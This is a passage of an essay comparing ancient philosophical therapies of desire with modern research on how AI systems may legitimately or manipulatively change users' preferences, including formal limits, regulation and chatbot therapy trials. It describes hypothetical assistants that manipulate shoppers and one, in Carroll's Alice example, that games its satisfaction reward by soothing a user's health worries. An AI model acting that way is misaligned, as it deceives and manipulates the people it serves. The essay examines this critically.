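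Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should ask a user's permission before showing her something likely to change her, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show her what it has inferred about her, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let her say it was a passing phase. But to ask permission properly, the system would have to predict how each item will change her, which is much harder than warning her that a film is violent. The platform may also dislike her answers. Carroll and colleagues imagine Meta asking users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and note that platforms have a conflict of interest over some of these wishes.

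### Four signs of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues discuss four things that might make influence manipulative: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Suppose a shopping assistant tells the woman that only two green coats are left.

Researchers can look for an incentive to manipulate by drawing a causal diagram. The assistant has this incentive if a path runs from its message, through the woman's wants, to the assistant's training score. But it may never have learned to exploit the incentive. A language model can also manipulate people without this incentive, because it has copied the way people talk in novels and on the internet.

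Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions will affect some objective, without claiming that it has a mind. In Ashton's version, the assistant intends the sale if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether she buys, foresees that the message will make her buy, and benefits when she does. Including intent separates a steady pattern from an accident, but researchers often can't tell what a language model foresees.

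Covertness is the degree to which the woman doesn't know how the assistant is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. When she knows, they call the influence persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. Ashton and Franklin disagree, and guilt trips support their view, since someone can know exactly what her sister is doing and still give in. Covertness is also hard to measure, since asking people whether a system changed them can prompt them to say yes.

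On one definition, an assistant's message harms a user if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. This requires a baseline, which raises the same difficulties as deciding what counts as doing nothing. The definition also doesn't settle cases that people judge differently, such as a form that registers everyone as an organ donor unless they object. The form may do a lot of good, but it works partly because people don't bother to opt out.

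The message about the coats could be true and still be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about recent crashes to keep you off a plane.

### A change the person can steer

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender shows Finley one jazz video after another, and becomes obsessed within weeks.

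Daniel, Elsa and Finley all end up with the same love of jazz, so if Elsa's case is worse, the reason must be how she came to love it. Ammann calls a change legitimate to the extent that the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time, while the cult worked to take away Elsa's ability to stop. Finley's case is in between, because nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but the platform chose them for its own commercial reasons and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

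This account, which Ammann describes as provisional, has the advantage that nobody has to decide whether jazz is worth loving. But people sometimes have good reason to give up the ability to stop the process. The woman might ask her assistant in the afternoon to block the shopping app at eleven, however much she pleads then. She can't redirect the process at eleven, but she designed it, so the test should probably count control she exercised earlier.

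### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran turn several of these ideas into formal limits on an AI system. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and general values such as security. The woman's urge to buy a coat tonight is in the first layer, and her idea of herself as someone who isn't wasteful is in the third.

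Kanwal and Tran's model tracks the person's preferences θ_t, their beliefs b_t and the state of the world x_t separately at each time t. It also separates the AI's action a_t from the design of the interaction m_t, such as an app's layout, for which the designers are responsible. A trajectory τ is the course of all these variables from time 0 to time T. The AI can only estimate the person's well-being, which it tries to increase over the trajectory while staying within five limits. Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, although here the designers set them and they need not be the person's own wishes.

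The limit on **inner coherence** is

J_coh(τ) = Σ γᵗ D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh, summed from t = 0 to T.

D_coh measures how strongly the layers favour different actions in the situation s_t, which consists of the world and her beliefs about it. The factor γ, at most 1, can give later conflict less weight, and ε_coh is the total conflict the designers will tolerate.

Suppose, with invented numbers and γ = 1, that the woman's conflict over clothes scores 2 a night, or 60 over thirty nights. A treatment that doubles the conflict for five nights and then ends it scores 20. An assistant that convinces her after the first night that she deserves the clothes scores 2. If the tolerance is 10, only the assistant passes. Kanwal and Tran would prefer that people adjust their practical goals to fit their deeper commitments, but the formula measures only whether the layers agree, not which one changed.

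The limit on **reflective endorsement**, a person's approval of the change after examining it, is

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.

D_refl is high if the person, looking back at time T, would prefer a readily available alternative to what happened. This allows an AI to nudge someone into exercise if she is glad of it later. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to find out what she thinks, which parts of the past she may imagine changing, and how to combine her layers when they conflict. The choice of T also matters, because she may be pleased with the coat at midnight but regret buying it when the bill arrives.

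**Bounded influence** limits how far and how fast an AI system may move someone. It compares her expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

Here d measures distance. The sum of these distances over time must not exceed a budget B, and no single distance may exceed δ_max. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.

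Because the formula adds up the distance at every step, it counts a lasting change repeatedly. A lasting shift of one unit in the first week of a year adds 52 units toward the limit, while the same shift in the last week adds 1. The limit therefore restricts an early and permanent cure most. The formula also compares averages, so a system equally likely to make the woman a compulsive shopper or a miser might appear not to have influenced her at all. Kanwal and Tran themselves say that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction.

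**Epistemic integrity** requires that the AI not make her factual errors worse:

E[ℰ(b_{t+1}^(j))] ≤ ℰ(b_t^(j)) for every belief b^(j) that shapes her preferences.

One way to measure the error ℰ is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gives an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the woman is 80% sure that her colleagues will remark on the coat and nobody does, her error is 0.64. If the assistant's questions had first lowered her confidence to 30%, the error would have been 0.09. Since the limit applies to beliefs and not to statements, it would also rule out misleading truths like the one about plane crashes. But it covers only factual error, so it can't settle whether being noticed is worth wanting.

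Kanwal and Tran describe the fifth limit, **empowerment under uncertainty**, only in words. The less sure an AI is about what someone wants, the more it should keep her options open. It isn't obvious how this applies to the shopping app, because blocking it gives her fewer options tonight but perhaps more money and freedom next month.

### Serving the old values or the new ones

People's values change, so an adviser that tries to serve a user's own values has to decide whether to follow the earlier or the current ones. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps to the values the user began with and may ignore a real change of mind. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever the user says now and may only help them make excuses.

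Lang imagines an adviser with two models of the user, one of her as she is and one of the person she would like to be, whose advice aims to bring her closer to being that person. Suppose she has said she wants to be a vegetarian, and now asks whether to eat the meat a generous host has cooked. The adviser reminds her of her aim, and she replies that she doesn't hold that view. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may want the meat and be disowning a value she still holds.

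Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser asks what she used to think, how she felt when it reminded her, and what is different now. She only has to give some reason to believe that her values have changed, not prove that eating meat is right. The adviser has to justify its doubts too. It asks for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained than when it is small. If the conversation settles nothing, the adviser leaves its models unchanged and waits for more evidence, but it never stops her from doing what she wants.

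Questioning sudden changes in wants more closely than slow ones is close to Stoic questioning, and it would suit the woman who announces at eleven at night that she has always loved clothes. But an adviser that does this accepts slow changes more easily, and an adviser she talks to every day would probably influence her slowly.

Lang recognises a more general form of this danger. A user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false description of herself and then come to fit it. He suggests that advisers should influence people cautiously by default and let users choose a stronger style. He rightly points out that advertisers, friends and family already influence people, often without such consent. However, an AI adviser might have a record of everything a user has bought, which few friends keep.

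### What people and rules say

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries to an existing survey, which asked them to describe in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Of the 1,500, 265 (18%) objected to AI that influences users or is biased, and only 12 were in favour. This trait drew the most objections, followed by behaving like a human, which 5% objected to.

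The survey didn't ask about influence directly, so the other 82% may also dislike it. But the 18% includes people who objected only to political bias, and two researchers who coded the same answers agreed only moderately. Many respondents wanted to make their own decisions, and some ruled out certain behaviour "unless" the user asked for it. Such conditions fit the idea that permission matters, but the answers were mostly about opinions and decisions rather than help with an unwanted desire.

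The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when the techniques appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman 2023) criticised a draft for covering behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what someone wants long before it changes what she does, and the connection would then be hard to trace. The Act as adopted in 2024 still refers to behaviour. It might cover an assistant that tricked the woman into a ruinous purchase, but would be harder to apply to one that taught her over two years to care about clothes.

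The draft also exempted subliminal techniques in approved therapy if the patient gave specific informed consent. Franklin and colleagues were wary of this because the European Medicines Agency did not regulate digital therapies.

OpenAI also publishes rules for its models. Its *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using them to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow a chain of command, partly because OpenAI values human autonomy. OpenAI comes first in the chain, then the developer who builds a product with the model, then the user. A shop that built an assistant would be the developer, so its instructions would outrank the woman's, within the limits OpenAI sets.

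Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and says that by good values it doesn't mean a fixed set of correct values. This gives the model more room to distinguish the mushroom-hater from the shopper. But Anthropic accepts that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate, which matters if outsiders want to check how it influences people.

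### The tests applied to the ancient schools

Nobody seems to have applied these modern tests to the Hellenistic schools, so the comparison below is an extrapolation. It leaves out intent because teachers in all three schools plainly meant to change their pupils. It also leaves out incentive, which here concerns how developers train a system.

| Test | Epicureans | Stoics | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
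| Does the pupil know how the teacher is influencing her? | Partly; Philodemus compared angry men to vengeful gods he didn't believe in | Mostly, but a teacher could hide an unpleasant treatment | Doubtful; Sextus chose weak arguments on purpose |
| Did she want to change? | Yes if she joined the Garden; no if she saw nothing wrong with herself | Often, and Chrysippus worked from her own view of the good | The Dogmatists hadn't asked for a cure |
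| Would she approve later? | Probably | Probably | Unclear, since she would suspend judgement about whether the change was good |
| Are her beliefs more accurate? | That is the aim, though some premises are false | That is the aim, with rare exceptions | Not the aim; she might lose confidence in something true |
| Is the change small and slow? | No for empty desires, which should go entirely | No, since passions should go entirely | Slow or sudden, but many wants remain in a milder form |
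| Can she stop or object? | With difficulty; Philodemus's teacher didn't tolerate disobedience | Yes in theory, since only she can assent | Yes, if she learns to argue back |
| What counts as harm? | Pain and anxiety | False judgement and vice | Disturbance |

The Stoics do best on the tests of how a person's wants are changed, but their full treatment would exceed almost any limit on the amount of change. A designer who adopted all the tests would therefore reject it, even for a pupil who understood it, asked for it and could leave.

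### When the influence also produces the approval

After a few months in the cult, Elsa sincerely loves jazz and is grateful to the people who taught her. Her approval, like the converted Bob's, came from the influence itself, so it seems a poor reason to call the change legitimate. Appealing to meta-preferences may run into the same problem. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change her preferences with her permission. For example, the shopping assistant might persuade the woman that feeling guilty about clothes is old-fashioned, and then she would welcome every coat.

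Ashton and Franklin reply that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change her wish to be healthy. They also say that nobody knows how easily a recommender could change such wishes, and an assistant that talks to her every day has far more chances to change them than a restaurant does.

Another reply is to ask people whether they approve of a change both before and after it, as Carroll and colleagues suggest for recommenders. This would protect Bob, who objects to conspiracy theories until one converts him. It is less effective against a long series of small steps. The woman might agree to each step beforehand and approve of it afterwards, yet end up with wants she would have rejected at the start.

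Kanwal and Tran can reply that endorsement is only one of their five limits. Conspiracy theories would make Bob's factual beliefs less accurate, so the epistemic integrity limit rules them out, but it allows philosophy lessons that contain no factual errors. This distinguishes the two cases even though Bob's scores are the same in both. But a single lesson that turned him from politics to philosophy would probably change him too quickly to meet the limit on influence, so he would need a slower course.

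The objection is also too broad if it means that approval is worthless whenever something caused it, since parents, teachers and friends help to cause everyone's values. Approval seems to be worth little when the influence behind it would have produced approval of whatever it promoted. The cult could probably have made Elsa love golf instead, so we can learn almost nothing about jazz from her gratitude. Daniel, however, might have listened for weeks and still been bored, so his enjoyment is some evidence that he found something worth enjoying.

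This extends Ammann's account, and developers could turn it into a test. They could give an assistant simulated shoppers, some who need a coat and some who don't, and vary the commission. The advice should depend on the shopper's needs, not the commission. If the assistant talks every shopper into buying, or every shopper out of it, their thanks are poor evidence that it helped them.

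## Whether desires change when beliefs are corrected

The Stoics do well on modern tests of legitimate influence because their teachers relied mostly on arguments that a pupil could examine and reject. This approach works only if arguments can change desires. If they can't, a healer who wants results has to use habits, images, surroundings or drugs, some of which are much harder to tell apart from manipulation.

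Posidonius (about 135–51 BCE), himself a Stoic, made the sharpest ancient attack on the Stoic view. He wrote a century and a half after Chrysippus and thought Chrysippus had made the mind too rational. His book on the emotions is lost, and most of what we know about it comes from Galen, a second-century CE doctor who quotes both men in books 4 and 5 of *On the Doctrines of Hippocrates and Plato*.

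### Posidonius against Chrysippus

Galen is a partisan source, because he preferred Plato's account of the soul and was glad to find a Stoic who agreed with it. Harriman (2022), in *Posidonius’ Two Systems*, notes that Teun Tieleman finds no meaningful difference in doctrine between Posidonius and Chrysippus. But Harriman accepts that Posidonius thought adults keep a non-rational, animal side that can produce emotions without a rational judgement. Richard Sorabji also defends Galen, in *Posidonius on the Irrational Forces in Emotion Galen's Report*, and warns that scholars who dismiss him are left with their own ideas of what a Stoic must have said. Even if Galen misrepresents Posidonius's doctrine, Posidonius's examples still need an answer.

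The first example is grief, which Chrysippus noticed softens with time even though the mourner still believes that something bad has happened. He suggested that the mourner's impulse to grieve weakens, which Sorabji takes to mean that she stops judging grief appropriate. Other Stoics said that the opinion behind distress has to be "fresh". In *Posidonius Judgements Insufficient for Emotion Exhaustion and Lack of Imagination*, Sorabji agrees with Posidonius that this doesn't explain why an old opinion should hurt less than a new one.

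In his own explanation, Posidonius used Plato's image of reason as a charioteer with two horses, anger and appetite. Trainers let a young horse run until it is tired or has had what it wanted, and then take the reins. He thought the emotional side of the soul wears itself out in the same way, and reason regains control even if the person's judgements haven't changed.

Cicero later gave the Stoics a better answer, that time lets people reflect and discover that a loss is smaller than it seemed. This is believable of someone two years after a bereavement, but less so of someone who has wept all afternoon and feels numb by evening. Desires can fade this quickly too. A woman who badly wants a coat at eleven at night may not care about it at breakfast, though she would still say it would suit her and that people would notice it.

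Posidonius also pointed out that people can accept that something terrible is coming and feel no fear until they picture it. He applied this to Cicero's case of the serious philosophers who don't weep over their lack of virtue. On his account, they have concluded by reasoning that this lack is a great evil, but they have no image of it. This explanation fits the case as well as Cicero's does, so we can't use the example to choose between them.

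In other examples, the emotion is present but the judgement is missing. Small children kick, bite and want to win even when there is no prize, and so do quails and crocodiles. Chrysippus thought that passions belong to reason and that reason arrives at about fourteen, so he had to deny that animals have passions, and most Stoics denied them to children as well. Galen says that Posidonius was ashamed to agree. In a similar story about adults, some drunk young men were behaving wildly while a woman played the pipes. The musician Damon told her to change the mode, and they calmed down at once. The new tune had no words, so it can hardly have corrected their beliefs.

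### What the Stoics could reply

Seneca could answer most of these examples with his distinction between an involuntary first reaction and a real passion, which requires assent. He thought animal rage only resembled anger, because a bellowing animal will suddenly stop and go back to eating. He also thought plays and music stir only first reactions in an audience.

Sorabji tests this defence in *Posidonius Judgements Not Necessary for Emotion Disowned Judgements Animals Music* with people who are afraid of flying, many of whom are convinced that it is safe. A Stoic can say that they waver in this conviction, and some do when the engine changes its note. But it seems strange to insist that a passenger gripping the armrest is afraid only while she wavers. Sorabji concludes that the Stoic judgements are often part of an emotion, but that sometimes people are afraid merely because something seems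 dangerous.

*What is Missing from the Judgemental Analysis?* draws further support from the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's experiments of the 1990s. When a rat hears a sound it has learned to associate with danger, the signal reaches the amygdala, a part of the brain that sets off bodily reactions, in about half the time it takes to reach the cortex, so the rat can freeze before it identifies the sound. LeDoux expected the same in humans. A shell-shocked soldier may know that he has only heard a door slam and still be unable to calm his reaction.

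LeDoux originally called the fast reaction fear. He later reserved that word for the conscious experience and called the reaction a response to threat, which is close to Seneca's position. So the dispute is partly about words, and the Stoics can keep their definition, but it doesn't help them much as therapists. If a shopper stops believing that she needs a coat but feels the same pull towards it every night, she still has a problem, whether or not a Stoic would call the pull a desire.

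Posidonius therefore recommended instruction for reason and habituation for the non-rational side. For children, habituation included diet, exercise and music in suitable rhythms, with rousing tunes for dull children and calming ones for wild children. He kept argument as part of the treatment, but he didn't expect the non-rational side to understand it.

### Williams's doubt

In his London Review of Books essay on Nussbaum, Bernard Williams raises a broader doubt about whether rigorous philosophy could have had a direct effect on the kind of suffering that people take to priests and doctors. "How many people can really have believed it?" he writes. He finds it strange to think of Chrysippus's logic mainly as a treatment for misery, and says we no longer expect a writer or teacher to relate to us as a therapist does.

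Williams admits that the Epicureans have the best case, because they blamed particular false beliefs, which at least makes clear what an argument was supposed to do. Sorabji, in the Gifford Archives, grants Williams's point about the problems psychoanalysts treat, but thinks Stoicism is more useful than psychoanalysis for ordinary setbacks.

Williams expresses disbelief more than he argues for it, and he doesn't discuss cognitive therapy, the obvious modern counterexample. The ancient teachers offered company, routine and attention along with their arguments. Even if their pupils felt better, we would still need to know which of these helped.

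### Cognitive therapy and its parts

Aaron Beck and Albert Ellis developed cognitive therapy in the 1950s and 1960s, and both credited the Stoics. A patient learns to notice thoughts such as "nobody is interested in what I say" and to check whether they are true. Sorabji points out that cognitive therapy treats only emotions the patient wants to lose and usually targets factual beliefs, while Chrysippus targeted beliefs about what is good or bad.

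Modern therapists also use more than argument. Sorabji describes a man who was afraid of having a heart attack although his doctors had ruled it out. When he thought one was coming, he did star jumps, and his belief weakened when nothing happened. Such a patient may have a vivid picture of himself lying dead on the floor, which the therapist replaces with a picture of him sitting in an armchair, imagining his death. Posidonius would have approved of replacing the picture.

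According to Sorabji, the therapy works very well for phobias and much better for bulimia than for anorexia, in which patients go on believing that they are too fat. He suspects that something besides judgement is involved. A cognitive therapist told him instead that anorexia involves many more judgements, some unconscious, and that therapists need time to find the important ones. That may be true, but it also lets a defender of the theory attribute any failure to a belief nobody has found yet.

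Component studies test the theory more directly by removing part of the treatment. In 1996 Neil Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 150 people with major depression to one of three treatments. One group received full cognitive therapy. Another learned to question passing negative thoughts but did not work on deeper beliefs. The third received only behavioural activation, in which a therapist helps the patient plan and do rewarding things. The full therapy did no better than either of the others, at the end or six months later. In a larger British trial of 440 adults, David Richards and colleagues (2016) compared behavioural activation with cognitive behavioural therapy and found almost identical depression scores after a year.

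These results show that people can recover from depression without a therapist disputing their beliefs. Beliefs may still matter, because Jacobson's team found that behavioural activation reduced negative thinking as much as cognitive therapy did. Perhaps patients who started seeing friends again discovered that someone was interested in what they said. The Stoics could accept that explanation, though it would make argument only one way of correcting a judgement. Depressed people often want too little, and behavioural activation tries to get them interested in things again, so neither trial was about losing a desire.

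### Trials of Stoic training

Researchers have also tested Stoic teaching itself on a small scale. In *The Effectiveness of a Stoicism‐Based Educational Package on Psychological Distress and Self‐Efficacy*, Boostani, Momeni and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 Iranian dialysis patients to Stoic training or a control group, and analysed the 50 who finished. For eight weeks, the trained patients listened to a 20-minute podcast based on texts such as Epictetus's *Discourses*, then discussed it individually with a researcher.

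A month after the training ended, the trained patients' average distress had fallen from 15.2 to 10.2 on a scale of 0 to 40, while the control group's had risen from 13.7 to 15.2. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the benefit was 4.75 points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 8.88). The trained patients also became more confident about managing their illness. But the control group had no podcasts or weekly conversations during the study, so friendly attention might explain some or all of the improvement.

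Boostani and colleagues cite an earlier trial by MacLellan and colleagues, in which Stoic training reduced brooding in anxious people. *Can stoic training develop medical student empathy and resilience?* reports that students spoke well of their training, but their questionnaire scores were mixed and the sample was too small to support firm conclusions. These studies measured symptoms, confidence and attitudes. Dialysis patients usually have to limit how much they drink, so a future trial could test whether Stoic training makes them crave water less or only makes the craving easier to bear.

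### Wanting something without liking it

Research on addiction deals with desire more directly. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting", a pull towards something, which cues can trigger, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. In experiments published in 1998, they destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats would have starved beside their food, but when sugar water entered their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats did, so they still seemed to like it.

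Berridge and Robinson think addictive drugs can do the reverse and make the wanting system oversensitive. A former smoker may then feel a strong pull when she smells smoke, even though she no longer enjoys cigarettes and believes they are killing her. They contrast this pull with ordinary desire for a goal, which depends on what a person believes and expects. The Stoic theory fits ordinary desire much better than it fits the smoker's pull.

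Human evidence comes from Parkinson's drugs called dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine in the brain. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in about 17% of those taking an agonist, compared with 7% of the others. The study looked at patients at only one point in time, but doctors often see these urges fade after they reduce the dose. A Stoic could say that the drug makes a coat look more attractive but the patient still has to assent to buying it. Even so, a doctor would be unwise to rely on argument alone and leave the dose unchanged.

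Thinking can still affect a craving. In a small brain-imaging study by Hedy Kober and colleagues (2010), smokers looked at pictures of cigarettes and reported less craving when they thought about the long-term consequences of smoking than when they thought about how good a cigarette would feel. The study measured desire, but only from moment to moment. The smokers presumably already knew that smoking was harmful, so their attention changed rather than their beliefs. Epictetus's daily exercises make sense on this view, since a belief may have little effect if a person doesn't recall it at the right time.

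### Therapy from a chatbot

An AI assistant can repeat an argument every night, and several trials have tested whether such conversations help people. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave about half of them a chatbot called Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks of treatment and again at eight weeks, symptoms had fallen more in the Therabot group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.9 of a standard deviation. Users said they could trust it about as much as a human professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

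Those are large effects, but people on a waiting list receive nothing, so the trial can't show what about Therabot helped. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) is more informative because it divided 147 adults among a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT and no treatment. After three weeks, depression scores had fallen further than with no treatment in both chatbot groups, by 0.47 standard deviations with the app and 0.44 with ChatGPT. The two chatbots didn't differ significantly on any measure, and neither significantly reduced anxiety. This was a pilot study with many dropouts and no later follow-up, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for the therapy app. The app also helped users look for solutions and did not specialise in disputing their beliefs.

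*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (2026) reports a similar result for a treatment that does target beliefs. The AI support got people to do more of their exercises over six weeks, but their symptoms improved no more than those of people using digital workbooks. However, university students with psychological distress had lower anxiety after 12 weeks with a conversational AI than those who attended group therapy in person, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

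Pooled results are weaker than Therabot's. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations but had almost no effect on anxiety. Eight of the ten trials used chatbots with prepared replies, which couldn't respond to an unexpected objection, as a good teacher would.

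Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, describes a meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative chatbots. The estimated reduction in depression was only 0.21, and a stricter calculation could not rule out zero. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months. In one longer trial, giving new and expectant mothers a chatbot for a year did not reduce their anxiety or depression (Yesil, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, 2026).

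All of these trials mainly measured symptoms. A person can become less depressed without wanting anything different, or can want new things because she is less depressed. The trials are some evidence that talking to an AI can help people feel better, at least for a few weeks, but they provide very little evidence about whether it can cure a desire.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that AI can change beliefs by argument is an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), who asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in a three-round conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with it. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

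This surprised many psychologists, who thought people hold such theories because the theories satisfy a need, such as feeling in control, and would therefore ignore evidence. In follow-up experiments in 2025, Costello and his colleagues varied the model's instructions. The effect largely disappeared when the model could not use facts and evidence, so politeness and attention were probably not responsible. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

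An Epicurean would welcome these results, because the model asked for each participant's own reasons and answered them, as a good teacher should. But most participants still believed their theory to some extent afterwards. The experiments also measured only beliefs and some intentions, such as willingness to argue with other believers, and not whether people lost the wish for control or special knowledge that may have attracted them to the theory. And the beliefs were factual. Someone can look up whether a building could collapse in a certain way, but there is no similar evidence about whether admiration is worth having.

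### Which desires argument can reach

Some desires clearly depend on beliefs. In another essay, Williams imagined a man who wants to drink from a bottle because he thinks it contains gin, when it really contains petrol. Once he learns the truth, he will normally stop wanting to drink it, because that desire depended on another one, for a gin and tonic.

Many of a shopper's desires depend on beliefs that can be corrected. She may want a coat because she thinks it is waterproof, or because she expects her colleagues to mention it, and she can find out if she is wrong. The conspiracy experiments suggest that patient argument about her own reasons could help, even if she is somewhat attached to the belief.

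The desires that most interested the ancient schools are harder to judge. A woman who wants to be admired may believe that admiration would make her happy, which is partly a factual prediction she can check against what happened after her last nine parcels arrived. But she may also value admiration for itself, and then anyone trying to change her mind has to find something she cares about more. Chrysippus advised starting from the patient's own view of the good, which seems sensible here. None of the trials above tested this advice on a desire for status, money or possessions, so the most important part of the Epicurean and Stoic theories remains plausible but unproved.

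Argument seems least likely to change a pull that returns whenever a cue appears, or a want that comes from a low mood or a drug. The strong Stoic claim that an adult's desire is always an act of assent holds in these cases only if we don't call the pull a desire. These cases are less of a problem for the Epicureans, who never relied on argument alone. Sextus claimed the least, since he expected people to still feel thirst after treatment.

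Researchers could test this further by recruiting people who want to stop wanting something, such as new clothes. One group would examine their reasons with an AI, another would practise new evening habits, and a third would spend the same time chatting about something else. At random moments over six months, the researchers would ask all of them what they believed about clothes and how much they wanted to buy some. If beliefs changed first and cravings followed, mainly in the first group, that would be some good evidence for Chrysippus's view.

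Treatments other than argument needn't be manipulative, because people can choose them for themselves. The woman who shops at night, for example, can decide in the afternoon to charge her phone in the kitchen.

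## Whether learning to want less is a cure or a loss

Epicurus's advice for making young Pythocles rich was "do not add to his store of money, but subtract from his desires." Seneca, who quotes this advice, thought it would also work for anyone who wanted Pythocles to have honour, lasting pleasure or a full old age.

An AI system could raise people's satisfaction in the same way, with worse results. Carroll and colleagues repeat a warning that systems optimised for users' future satisfaction will tend to make users' wants easier to satisfy. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well, and to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. Because its training rewarded her future satisfaction, the assistant has learned that calming her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without feeling guilty.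 Her satisfaction is real, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

Some people do gain by wanting less, such as a man who stops pining for someone who has married somebody else. It is harder to say what makes his case different from Alice's.

### Three ways to the same score

Suppose a system measures a user's satisfaction as the share of her wants she has fulfilled. She starts with ten wants and has fulfilled four.

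| What the system does | Wants | Fulfilled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Helps her fulfil four more | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Persuades her to drop five unfulfilled wants | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Gives her twenty new wants and fulfils them at once, such as wants for short videos | 30 | 24 | 80% |

Training would favour whichever of the last three was easiest, and talking someone out of learning the violin is usually easier than teaching her to play. Kanwal and Tran point out more generally that we can't tell from satisfaction alone whether a system respects people's agency or shapes what they want.

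In *The Desire Machine*, the philosopher Paul Forrester imagines an extreme case, in which minor brain surgery makes a person want everything that actually happens. She is never frustrated again, but she approves of every injustice and becomes lethargic because she has no wish to change anything. The view that a good life consists of satisfied desires implies that she should have the operation.

As in Bob's case, it matters which version of the person judges the change. Forrester finds that a person judging by their earlier desires could not give up even a childhood ambition to be an astronaut, while one judging by their later desires would approve of the machine. Requiring desires to be consistent doesn't help much, since someone with no desires meets that requirement.

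His solution is to add up the satisfied desires, weighting each by how much its object is worth wanting. If each original want in the table has a weight of 1 and each want for a video has a weight of 0.1, the last three rows score 8, 4 and 6, so real help now comes first. But dropping five wants leaves the user's score at 4, where it started. An Epicurean would object that an unfulfilled desire for fame hurts, so losing it should count as a gain, but would agree with Forrester that some things are more worth wanting than others, whatever the user wants.

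### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers call a desire that has adjusted to what is available an adaptive preference. Elster's model in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used the fable to argue against utilitarians who think it right to satisfy people's desires. If people can adapt to anything, every policy will satisfy them, so their satisfaction can't show which policy to choose. The fox would also have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

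Elster made an exception for people who shape their own desires on purpose, as a Stoic or a Buddhist does. They want to have desires that fit the world, whereas the fox's desire changes without his awareness. Elster also noticed that people like the fox tend to go too far and belittle what they can't have, instead of learning to appreciate what they can.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, doubts that a meta-preference is enough. He borrows Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. An AI assistant that removed those desires at her request would reinforce the obedience she was taught.

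Colburn asks instead whether the explanation for a desire has to stay hidden from the person who has it. The fox can't go on sincerely thinking the grapes are sour once he knows that he thinks so only because they are out of reach, whereas a Stoic can say exactly how she is changing her desires and keep changing them. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replied that Colburn had not shown anything wrong with desires that people form covertly. Even if Bruckner is right, Colburn's question is useful to ask about an AI assistant. If Alice's assistant told her that it was soothing her because contented users raise its score, she would probably stop feeling soothed.

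### People who ask for too little

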